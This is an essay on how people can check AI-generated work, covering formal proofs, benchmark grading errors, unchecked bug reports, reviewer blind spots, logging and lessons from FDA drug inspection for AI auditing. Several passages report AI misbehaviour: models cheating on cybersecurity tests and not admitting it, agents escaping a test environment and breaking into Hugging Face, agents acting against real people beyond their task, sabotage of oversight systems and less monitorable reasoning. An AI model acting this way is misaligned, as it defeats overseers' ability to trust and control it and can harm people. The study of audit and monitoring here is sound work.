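A test shows only that a program worked on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, stated in a specification, for every input the proof covers. Experts used to write such proofs largely by hand, and verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The team automatically converted these tests into specifications, according to the Russian software news site OpenNET (2026). Claude then had to prove that the test program would not fail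 on any input of up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of the program's internal checks.

Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could finish the proof. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a block of memory.

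The proofs are about 180 million lines long. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any proof that contains an invalid one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it. A human reviewer would get tired long before the end and might be lenient with an author who has a good reputation.

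Mathematicians can use the same method. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. A mathematician who wants to rely on it must still confirm that the statement it proves is Fermat's, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. That is easy because the statement is short and famous. Software rarely has a specification that short, and often has no written specification at all.

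### Whether the proof is about the right property

Suppose a laboratory uses a program to calculate how much active ingredient a tablet contains, and the program always returns 95 percent, whatever the peak areas are. It never crashes, so a proof like those for the 123 libraries would succeed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs like this, in which software runs normally but breaks the rules it should follow. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs and had the most success with the simplest ones, but somebody still has to know what the program is supposed to do.

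The library proofs also apply only to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Compiling the library for a different processor produces different instructions, which the proofs do not cover.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little a proof can establish even when the checker accepts it. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short coding problems. It wrote the programs in Dafny, a language with its own proof checker. A Dafny programmer can add a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the program's result. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a good postcondition would require the result to be in the list and at least as large as everything else in it.

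The researchers counted how many of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had one that referred to a separately written specification:

| Problem collection | Attempts accepted by the checker | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
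| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, the checker accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, but only about 31 had a proof tied to the specification. Almost 95 percent had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program would finish, but not that it solved the problem.

The model was not cheating, because the researchers' instructions, copied from an earlier study, gave Dafny sample results to assume rather than prove. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so 1.9 percent is not the share of good programs. Still, a customer who knew only that 99.1 percent of the programs had passed verification would know very little about whether they worked.

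The researchers then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to the specification. On two other problem collections, 11 and 15 percent of its verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. A weak specification is one possible reason. If the postcondition for the largest-number program requires only that the result be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 will pass verification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

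People therefore still have to compare the specification with what the user needs, even when proofs are easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this comparison has become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but the failure rates in Vempaty's second experiment support it.

People can check AI-generated work, especially with good tools. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of its systems. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the part of the work that the checker accepts without checking, which had made one theorem weaker than intended. Succinct's reviewers found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the proofs easier to examine, and they recommend building one as early as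 possible.

Users can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes formally verified code. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company had always explained which parts it verified and what it assumed. But he also wrote that it is important not to oversimplify these guarantees for a larger audience, and the company began rewriting its documentation.

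### When the answer key is wrong

Many calculations have a single right answer, so a grader can compare the AI's number with an expert's. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this for theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. To make grading automatic, they rewrote the questions so that each answer was a number, or a series of numbers, that was hard to guess. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3.

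The researchers initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems. They then rechecked those problems, consulted the specialists who had supplied them, and found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. With those errors corrected, Astra's answer was right in every case.

This will happen more often as AI improves. Suppose the experts' answers are wrong on 4 problems out of 50. A weak AI system gets those 4 right but 20 others wrong, so the experts are at fault in 4 of the 24 mismatches the grader sees. A stronger system gets those 4 right and only one other wrong, so the experts are at fault in 4 of the 5 mismatches. A grader who always trusted the experts would report an accuracy of 90 percent for the stronger system, when its true accuracy is 98 percent.

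By rechecking the mismatches, Chandra and colleagues could find cases where the expert was wrong and Astra was right. They would have missed cases where both made the same mistake, because the grader would have counted those answers as correct. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Reworking a random sample of the matching answers would show how common such mistakes are.

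The grader also checked only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 physics problems that test derivations, is based on the view that a matching number does not prove the argument behind it is valid. This matters little to a physicist who needs only the number, but a lot to one who plans to reuse the method on another problem.

Benchmarks other than TheoPhysEval also have faulty grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts regraded leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations, as well as models that were close to the maximum score. The published scores had understated the models' performance.

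### Too many findings to check

Even when a check is fairly decisive, someone needs time to make it. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview search 281 open-source projects for security flaws. By May 22, 2026, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, about 8 percent, and confirmed 1,726.

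That is a success rate of 90.8 percent. If the reviewed cases were typical, the other 21,119 would include about 19,200 real flaws and 1,900 false alarms, and only checking would tell them apart. If the firms began with the most convincing cases, the share of false alarms among the rest would be higher. The rate may also overstate how useful the findings are, because on its progress page for the program, Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if it duplicates another or the software's maintainers decide not to fix it.

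The later steps were slower still. By May 22, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and had put 97 fixes into their software. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. A better model would make this shortage worse unless it could also check the findings in a way that maintainers trusted.

### Choosing between research plans

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can judge work whose quality can't be checked decisively. They gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced safety researchers supplied the reference answers.

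Getting reliable answers from the researchers was hard. Four of them scored each set of proposals separately on a scale from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people from different pairs, who had not influenced each other. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement was 53 percent, compared with about 50 percent by chance. After the discussions, it was 68 percent for the judgments in which researchers felt strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

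The final test used only confident judgments in which the two proposals differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which people agreed an estimated 77 percent of the time. These were fairly clear cases, so people would probably agree less often on a typical pair.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favorite in 60 percent of the pairs. The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points, so the human lead is probably real, but it is less clear that Fable 5 did better than guessing. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would have about a 4 percent chance of scoring at least 60 percent. If ten models guessed independently, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one scored that high.

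Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A high score on those general tests is evidently a poor guide to how well a model judges proposals.

A company might try to make up for weak judgment by having many AI reviewers vote. If each reviewer agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time and made its mistakes independently, the majority vote of 13 reviewers would agree with the experts 77 percent of the time, the same as one person. But 13 copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would help much less.

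The models may have a particular weakness that developers can fix. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs were all part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one fits the question. An experienced researcher may prefer a proposal that fits less neatly but is more likely to work.

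TASTE measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong, since nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which worked. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Larger tests require other compromises. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can recognize unsound methods. They used existing reviews as a stand-in for the right answer and had experts judge 327 proposals directly.

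*IdeaTaste* (2026) checked more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals against the papers that people published in 2026. The six models that wrote the proposals had read the research available up to 2025. They covered similar topics to the papers but rarely arrived at the same specific approaches. Experts who compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not simply found good ideas that people had missed.

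In the same comparison, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who takes clear, confident writing as a sign of careful thought will therefore overrate AI-written proposals. Purolea's owner may have made a similar mistake with the procedures AI agents wrote.

The Unjournal's *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* cites an estimate that AI reviews could free up perhaps $1.5 billion worth of scientific resources a year in the United States alone. The project is comparing AI reviews with expert ones to find out whether the AI reviews are good enough. No comparable test appears to exist for AI-written safety cases or factory procedures.

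### Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers miss is to plant known errors in AI-written work, ask professionals to review it as usual, and count how many they catch. Agreement between reviewers doesn't measure this, because they may all miss the same errors. If half of the reviewers also see a note from an AI system approving the work, the difference in errors caught between the two groups shows how much reviewers rely on the note. Timing both groups would show whether reviewers spend less effort once the AI has approved the work. TASTE and TheoPhysEval did not measure any of this, so a company can't use their results to learn how many mistakes its own reviewers miss.

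A company can make a rough estimate without planting errors if two people review the same work separately:

estimated total errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors and reviewer B finds 10, including 8 that A also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15 errors. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so they probably missed one.

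The formula works only if the reviewers have different blind spots. Suppose the document really contains 30 errors, and spotting 15 of them requires knowledge that neither reviewer has. A and B could find the same errors as before, and the estimate would still be 15. They would think they had missed one error when they had missed 16. This is a serious danger when an AI model reviews the work of another copy of itself, or when people have learned the subject from the same model.

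People may still have to rely on AI reviewers for some work. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* raises the possibility that models will write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Using reviewers from different developers, and testing them with planted errors, would give some protection against blind spots that the models share. A company would need to keep the planted errors secret and keep changing them, because a model that had seen them in training could recognize them without being any better at finding new ones.

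### Records of how the AI worked

Reviewers who can't judge a result may try to judge how the AI reached it. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that this visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of what they do. Asking a model afterward is also unreliable. The institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

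Records outside the model's control, such as logs of the commands it ran and the files it changed, are more useful. A reviewer can use them to check whether the model ran the tests it reported, and whether it took more than one run to pass them. The reviewer can't use them to judge whether a research plan is good.

A company's own test results also need a record of changes. In September 2026, OpenAI published a web page of figures for Astra, including the share of answers in which the model made things up. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used saved copies of the page to trace changes to the figures. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., showed a rate of 4.2 percent. By 5:20 p.m. the page showed 2 percent, and four other measures had also changed.

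OpenAI replied that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. That could well be true, since the rate for an older model also fell, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, and a correction to the test would affect both models. But outsiders could not check this from the web page, and they knew about the earlier figures only because an independent archive happened to save them. They could have answered most of the questions with a public log of each change and the reason for it.

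### Who audits AI now

Government institutes, private evaluators and security firms all do some of this checking, but they mostly test AI models rather than the code and research the models produce. The two tasks overlap when a model works as a researcher.

UK AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, has tested for that overlap. It placed three Anthropic models in simulations where they worked as research assistants at an AI company, and looked for signs that they would sabotage the research, for example by adding subtle bugs to the systems meant to oversee AI. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. UK AISI had access to it through a collaboration with Anthropic, and such access continues only while the company agrees to it.

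Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the law. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers concern the model and its risks, so they do not include a general right to inspect all the work the model produces for users.

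The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face in August 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites the investigation as evidence that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend. The security firms that check Claude's bug reports work with Anthropic and review the findings it supplies. This is a sensible way to check whether the reported flaws are real, but it can reveal little about the flaws Claude missed.

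Auditors can also cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It stopped its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, after several teams had worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of test design. This work left staff less time to evaluate models.

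There appears to be no public count of the people who audit AI across all these organizations, and no qualification that all of them require. Fellowships are one way into the field. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each group, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. With almost one mentor for every fellow, the program can't grow much without more mentors. Only some of its fellows will become auditors.

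In 2026, MATS also tried to test judgment directly by having applicants for its experimental projects evaluate an invented research idea. About 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who had reached the third stage of selection took the exercise. Graders placed them in one of four levels, from below to above expectations, and used a separate label, "Cheated", for those who had misused AI tools. This label is particularly useful when hiring people to check AI-generated work, because applicants who let a model do the evaluation haven't shown that they can disagree with one.

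Funders see a shortage of good evaluations as well as people. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, argued in a call for proposals that tests of what AI systems can do were not on track to fill the role people expected of them. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. A grant of that length can pay for a new test or a small team, but it offers little job security to someone considering a career checking other people's AI.

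## What the drug record predicts for AI auditing, and where the comparison fails

People have proposed an "FDA for AI" since at least 2017, and most of them want a regulator to approve AI systems before companies release them. Checking the work that AI systems produce is closer to what FDA's inspectors do, but the debate over approval has already covered many of the similarities and differences between drugs and AI.

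### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes one of the fullest cases in favor. The British research institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other companies build products on, with the riskiest class of medical device. It concluded that the models are at least as complex as these devices and potentially as dangerous, and that developers should have to prove them safe before release. It also warned that compliance costs could favor large companies, that FDA's methods suit products with a narrow use, and that a regulator may come to depend on the industry's own experts.

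The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the idea of an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It argues that FDA's approach fits a finished application, such as a program that screens job applicants, better than the general model it is built on, because nobody can list all the uses of a general model in advance. Many AI systems also keep changing, unlike a drug.

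Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, turned such doubts into a list of conditions. Approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, see whether the maker has run the required tests, measure the main risks and stop unapproved sales. AI meets these conditions poorly so far. For example, a company can change a model's behavior by training it a little further, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Carpenter and Ezell stress that AI's fit with these conditions could improve, and that their analysis does not show approval to be impossible.

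In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that officials might have companies prove new AI models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A reply titled *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that FDA's caution has led to many deaths. FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay adds that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

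The critics prevailed in Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary review and ruled out mandatory licensing (Just Security, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). In September, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told a G20 session that an FDA for AI would be a disaster because companies release new models every two months. But in October, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for one (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

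Sacks also said that governments could consider disclosure rules and audits, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). The critics object mostly to delay, and an auditor who checks work after a model's release does not delay the model. But this auditor lacks the leverage that comes with approval power. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with an agency that can hold up the next one. AI auditors who cannot hold up a release need another way to make companies cooperate.

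Governments have other powers, but some are too drastic for routine use. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the White House used export controls to block foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, weeks after setting up the voluntary review. Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. A government is unlikely to impose such an order on a company for keeping incomplete logs.

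### The argument from drugs to AI

The case for learning from drug inspection rests on five premises:

1. Drug regulators relied on finished records that could look correct when the work behind them was false.
2. Inspectors could expose the falsification once they had original records that the falsifier could not erase, the skill to read them, the power to act and a reason to look.
3. FDA took years to spread that ability through its workforce, because it started after a scandal and had few experienced people to teach the others.
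4. People who rely on AI-generated work also see a finished product that can look correct when it is wrong.
5. Whoever builds audit capacity for AI will face the same causes of delay.

If all five are true, AI auditors will need the same kinds of records, skills and powers as drug regulators, and will get them late unless someone starts developing them early.

The evidence for the premises about drugs is fairly good, although it comes largely from companies that were caught. The similarity between an AI-written report and a table of test results also seems clear. The premise about delay is the weakest, because AI auditors might start before a scandal, learn faster or use AI themselves. One way to test that premise is to compare its predictions with what has happened so far.

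### Predictions, and how AI compares

If AI follows the drug pattern, auditors will get money and powers only after something goes badly wrong. Congress required companies to prove drugs safe in 1938, after the medicine elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. It added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after the morning sickness drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The FDA's data audits also followed a crisis, the generic drug scandal.

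Other industries have sometimes sought regulation themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that American aviation leaders pushed for federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought air travel could not reach its commercial potential without them. AI companies could decide they need trustworthy audits for the same reason.

A serious incident does not automatically lead to a thorough audit. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. At Able, by comparison, four inspectors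 spent 29 days going through the files and could follow up on whatever they found. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because it covers only a narrow set of incidents.

The history of drug regulation also suggests that skilled auditors are of little use without protected records. Able's software had stored failing results for years before anyone from FDA looked at them. If an AI company keeps no logs in 2026, even a well-trained auditor won't be able to reconstruct that year's work in 2033. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to work and then don't, compares the records they need with those on aircraft. After a crash, investigators check what the pilots said against the flight data recorder, which stores what the aircraft did. An AI agent needs a similar log that it cannot edit.

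Carpenter and Ezell warn that developers might not document some of their internal tests. Requiring this documentation is probably the least burdensome early step, and the AI Now Institute notes that record-keeping duties also give enforcers something specific to act on later.

Logs alone would not stop a company from misleading an auditor with genuine data, as Able's analysts did when they swapped vials. Goyal and colleagues simulated an AI version of this trick. They trained 1,500 small models and built a program to judge whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a question or its answer to a different one. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive. For measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people, asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than deeper access. The models were tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence of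 how much access an auditor of a large model needs. But it suggests that auditors who suspect substitution should insist on access to the model's internal calculations, and could negotiate over access when investigating simpler questions.

If AI auditing follows the drug record, companies will also learn the rules from other companies' citations. The Purolea letter fits this pattern, but Europe's draft rules on AI do not.

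If AI auditing follows the drug record, companies will also have to supply most of the reviewers. FDA has about one drug investigator for every 23 factories, and its current inspection program encourages companies to develop quality systems that can work "without extensive regulatory oversight". Carpenter and Ezell add that a compliance department makes a company easier to observe, because the department produces the reports that a regulator reads. OpenAI and Anthropic already have staff who document how the companies assess catastrophic risks.

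A government could do more of the checking itself. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, roughly 300 times the number of FDA drug investigators. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in accounting. They admit that this arrangement has failed badly when auditors depended on a few large clients, as happened with the energy company Enron, so they want the industry to find ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. The Able case showed that reviewers need protection from managers who want a passing result, whoever employs them.

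Finally, staff turnover will probably limit how fast auditing capacity grows. Brundage and colleagues expect governments to struggle to retain AI experts, but the cause may differ from the FDA's, whose investigators left mainly because of travel. An AI auditor can read logs from an office. Pay will probably matter more, because AI companies want to hire the same people. Many of these experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but fear that excluding every shareholder would leave too few auditors.

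The higher its turnover, the more auditors an organization must recruit to grow. One with 100 auditors that loses 22 a year, about FDA's recent rate, must recruit 42 to grow by 20 percent. If it loses only 11, it must recruit 31.

### The cost of a slow start

FDA's inspectors entered Able on May 2, 2005. The agency then took this long to act on what they had learned:

| Step | Date | Time since the inspection began |
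|---|---|---|
| New inspection program | May 2010 | 5 years |
| Program fully effective, by McDowall's dating | May 2012 | 7 years |
| Final FDA guidance on data integrity | December 2018 | over 13 years |

The seven-year figure is uncertain because inspectors may have begun using the new method in 2010. The delay in the guidance does not seem unusual, though. The court ruled on Barr's retesting in February 1993, and McDowall notes that FDA did not finalize its guidance on out-of-specification results until 2006, also about thirteen years later.

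Such delays would matter more for AI if the amount of work to check grows quickly. A simple formula shows how much:

share audited after *t* years = starting share × (growth factor of audit capacity ÷ growth factor of AI output)ᵗ

Suppose that AI output doubles every year and audit capacity grows by 20 percent a year. Each year, the share of output that auditors can check falls to 1.2 ÷ 2, or 0.6, of the previous year's level. After seven years it is 0.6⁷, or about 3 percent, of its starting level. If auditors could check one output in ten at the start, they could check about one in 360 after seven years.

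The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and none of the growth rates below is a measurement:

| Yearly growth in AI output | Yearly growth in auditors | Yearly growth in work each auditor can check | Share audited after 7 years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none | 0.8% |
| 100% | 20% | none | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | none | 21% |
| 100% | 20% | 50% | 48% |
| 100% | 20% | 67% | about 100% |
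| 100% | 20% | 100% | 358% |

Hiring matters less here than whether AI tools keep increasing the amount of work each auditor can check. With output doubling and the number of auditors growing by 20 percent each year, each auditor would have to check about 67 percent more work every year to keep the audited share of output constant. If a new tool let every auditor check ten times as much work, but nothing improved afterward, that share would fall back to its starting level in about four and a half years.

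As the share of outputs they check falls, a small group of auditors can still measure how reliable a kind of work is, even when they can no longer catch most of the mistakes. If they correctly judge 300 randomly chosen outputs to be sound, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, whether the company produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. But an error rate of 1 percent would mean 100 errors in the first case and 100,000 in the second, and the sample would not find them. The auditors need a separate sample for each model and task, because one model's good record on tax forms is little evidence of how well another does chemistry.

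### Where the comparison fails

Able's software stored the signal, the settings and the sample weights, so an inspector could recalculate a result. Its audit trail did not record anyone's reasons, so inspectors inferred them from patterns, such as an analyst changing a weight until the test passed. A complete log of an AI agent's work may also not show why the model gave one answer instead of another, but auditors can look for similar patterns in it. If the agent recommends one research plan over another, however, they have no calculation to repeat.

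Looking inside a model can help answer some questions. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. In their own test on four large language models, a little internal access greatly improved lie detection, but more access did not always help with kinds of lies that were new to the detector.

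Penalties also work differently for AI. McDowall attributes the fraud at Able to pressure from managers, easy opportunity and the analysts' desire to keep their jobs. A regulator can change all of these by punishing managers and protecting the software. An AI model has no job to lose and debarment would not deter it, so penalties can only influence the people who train, choose and supervise it. Even that may be hard, since large technology companies often treat fines as a budgeted expense, according to the AI Now Institute.

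Developers can retrain a model and correct every copy of it, whereas a drug laboratory that dismisses one analyst changes only one person's work. But a model trained on the auditor's test questions may pass without improving in other respects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to train on those questions. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive data in their tests, which could later reveal a broken promise.

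Audit techniques are also likely to become outdated faster for AI. FDA kept much of its 2010 wording when it revised the inspection program in 2019, so an inspector who had learned to search chromatography software could use that skill for many years. Brundage and colleagues write that an AI audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change their models and the surrounding software. If models last 10 to 15 months, six to eight generations would pass in the seven years between the Able inspection and McDowall's date for the new program. Familiarity with one model's behavior would soon be useless, but the ability to trace a claim to its source should remain useful.

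An even more important difference is that an AI system can make errors without intending to deceive. Many of FDA's warning signs, such as repeated tests and backdated records, arise because someone is trying to hide a failure. An AI system can repeat the same wrong limit across several factory documents, which then agree with one another. To find the error, the auditor needs evidence the system didn't produce, such as a published standard, a physical measurement or a supplier's delivery record.

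The auditor may also share the model's blind spots. At Able, reviewers failed to report falsification because they took part in it, but an honest reviewer can also fail if the reviewer and the writer learned the subject from the same AI system. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent of errors will get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 11 percent will get past both, and adding more reviewers with that blind spot cannot reduce the figure below 10 percent. Drug regulators had a milder version of this problem when the same consultant taught many of them.

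### What is easier with AI

Testing a tablet destroys it, so Able's inspectors could not retest the atenolol tablet that had released 30.9 percent of its drug. An AI auditor, by contrast, can rerun a model with the same instructions as often as necessary, if the developer has kept that version. A fault that appears in 5 percent of runs has a more than 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent runs. Companies can also abuse repetition by running an agent ten times and delivering the answer that looks best, so they need to log every run, including discarded ones.

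Software can also screen every output, which FDA could never do with tablets or paper files. Suppose a company's AI systems produce a million documents, of which 1 percent contain a serious error. A screening program catches 90 percent of the bad documents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with a serious error | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 990,000 without one | 19,800 | 970,200 |

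People then have to read 28,800 documents instead of a million, and about a third of those 28,800 will contain an error. The weak point is the 1,000 missed errors in the last column, which the company will not know about unless someone also reads a random sample of the documents the program passed.

For some software, computer-checked proofs can work even better than screening, as long as they prove the right property. Just Security identifies cybersecurity as another area with fairly clear answers, because a model either exploits a particular weakness or it doesn't. The executive order directs the National Security Agency to develop tests of this kind.

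These advantages make the coverage table's more optimistic rows plausible for code and calculations. They help much less with research plans, factory procedures and safety cases, because nobody has a reliable way to check those automatically.

### Will AI auditors make human ones unnecessary?

For code with a good specification, they may come close. Human auditors will probably still be needed, because somebody has to check whether an AI auditor works, and a second AI system with the same blind spots would approve the same mistakes. Today's models are also poor at choosing between research proposals, but that is a weaker reason, because the models may improve.

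People can test an AI auditor by planting errors, rechecking a random sample of what it approved, and comparing its conclusions with events in the physical world. This takes far fewer people than reading all the work. But these people would have to notice errors that a very capable system had missed, so they would need to be more skilled than most reviewers are now. They would also need regular practice at checking work themselves, which a company has little reason to pay for if its AI auditor seems to work well.

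### Did drug inspection work well enough to copy?

There are good reasons to doubt it. Seven preapproval inspections missed the fraud at Able, and McDowall thinks laboratories have learned very little since. FDA has had trouble enforcing other promises too. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

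This is a strong objection to copying FDA's whole system, but it weakens the predictions less, because most of them come from the failures. Inspectors missed Able's fraud when they read paper and exposed it when they searched the software, so the case for keeping and reading original records does not depend on FDA having done its job well.

The objection is strongest on results, because nobody can show how much falsification fell after FDA changed its method. FDA never measured how common it was. AI auditors can avoid that mistake by collecting a baseline now. Brundage and colleagues recommend regularly publishing figures on how much audit capacity exists, how fast it is growing, and how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. No comparable figures appear to exist for drug inspectors. A second AI auditor could also repeat some audits from scratch.

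### Is falsification the wrong model for AI errors?

Most AI errors resemble those of a badly calibrated balance more than those of a dishonest analyst. A balance that reads 2 percent low does so for every sample, and the laboratory can discover this by weighing an object of known mass. Planted errors serve the same purpose when people review AI-written work. Auditors of AI therefore have at least as much to learn from how laboratories validate instruments as from how the FDA catches fraud.

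Fraud detection is still useful because people decide which AI results to deliver. A manager under pressure to release software can hide a failed run as easily as Able's managers hid a failed test. Some AI models have also cheated on tests and not disclosed it, and an auditor can look for that in the logs without deciding whether a model can have intentions. In 1991, FDA likewise refused to wait for proof of intent before distrusting a company's data.

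### What a training program would contain

The lessons from drug regulation that also apply to AI are that auditors need to work from original records, look for what is missing, know the subject, and practice on real systems. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors of advanced AI in tiers. Candidates would first learn about AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity or biological risks. People without accreditation could join audits in limited roles and learn on the job. Brundage and colleagues also suggest recruiting academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills.

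Their proposal is for audits of AI companies, so a program for checking AI-generated work would need more practice on the work itself. It might include these exercises:

| Exercise | What it teaches |
|---|---|
| Trace one number in an AI-written report to the run that produced it, then look for runs the report leaves out | Factual and contextual integrity |
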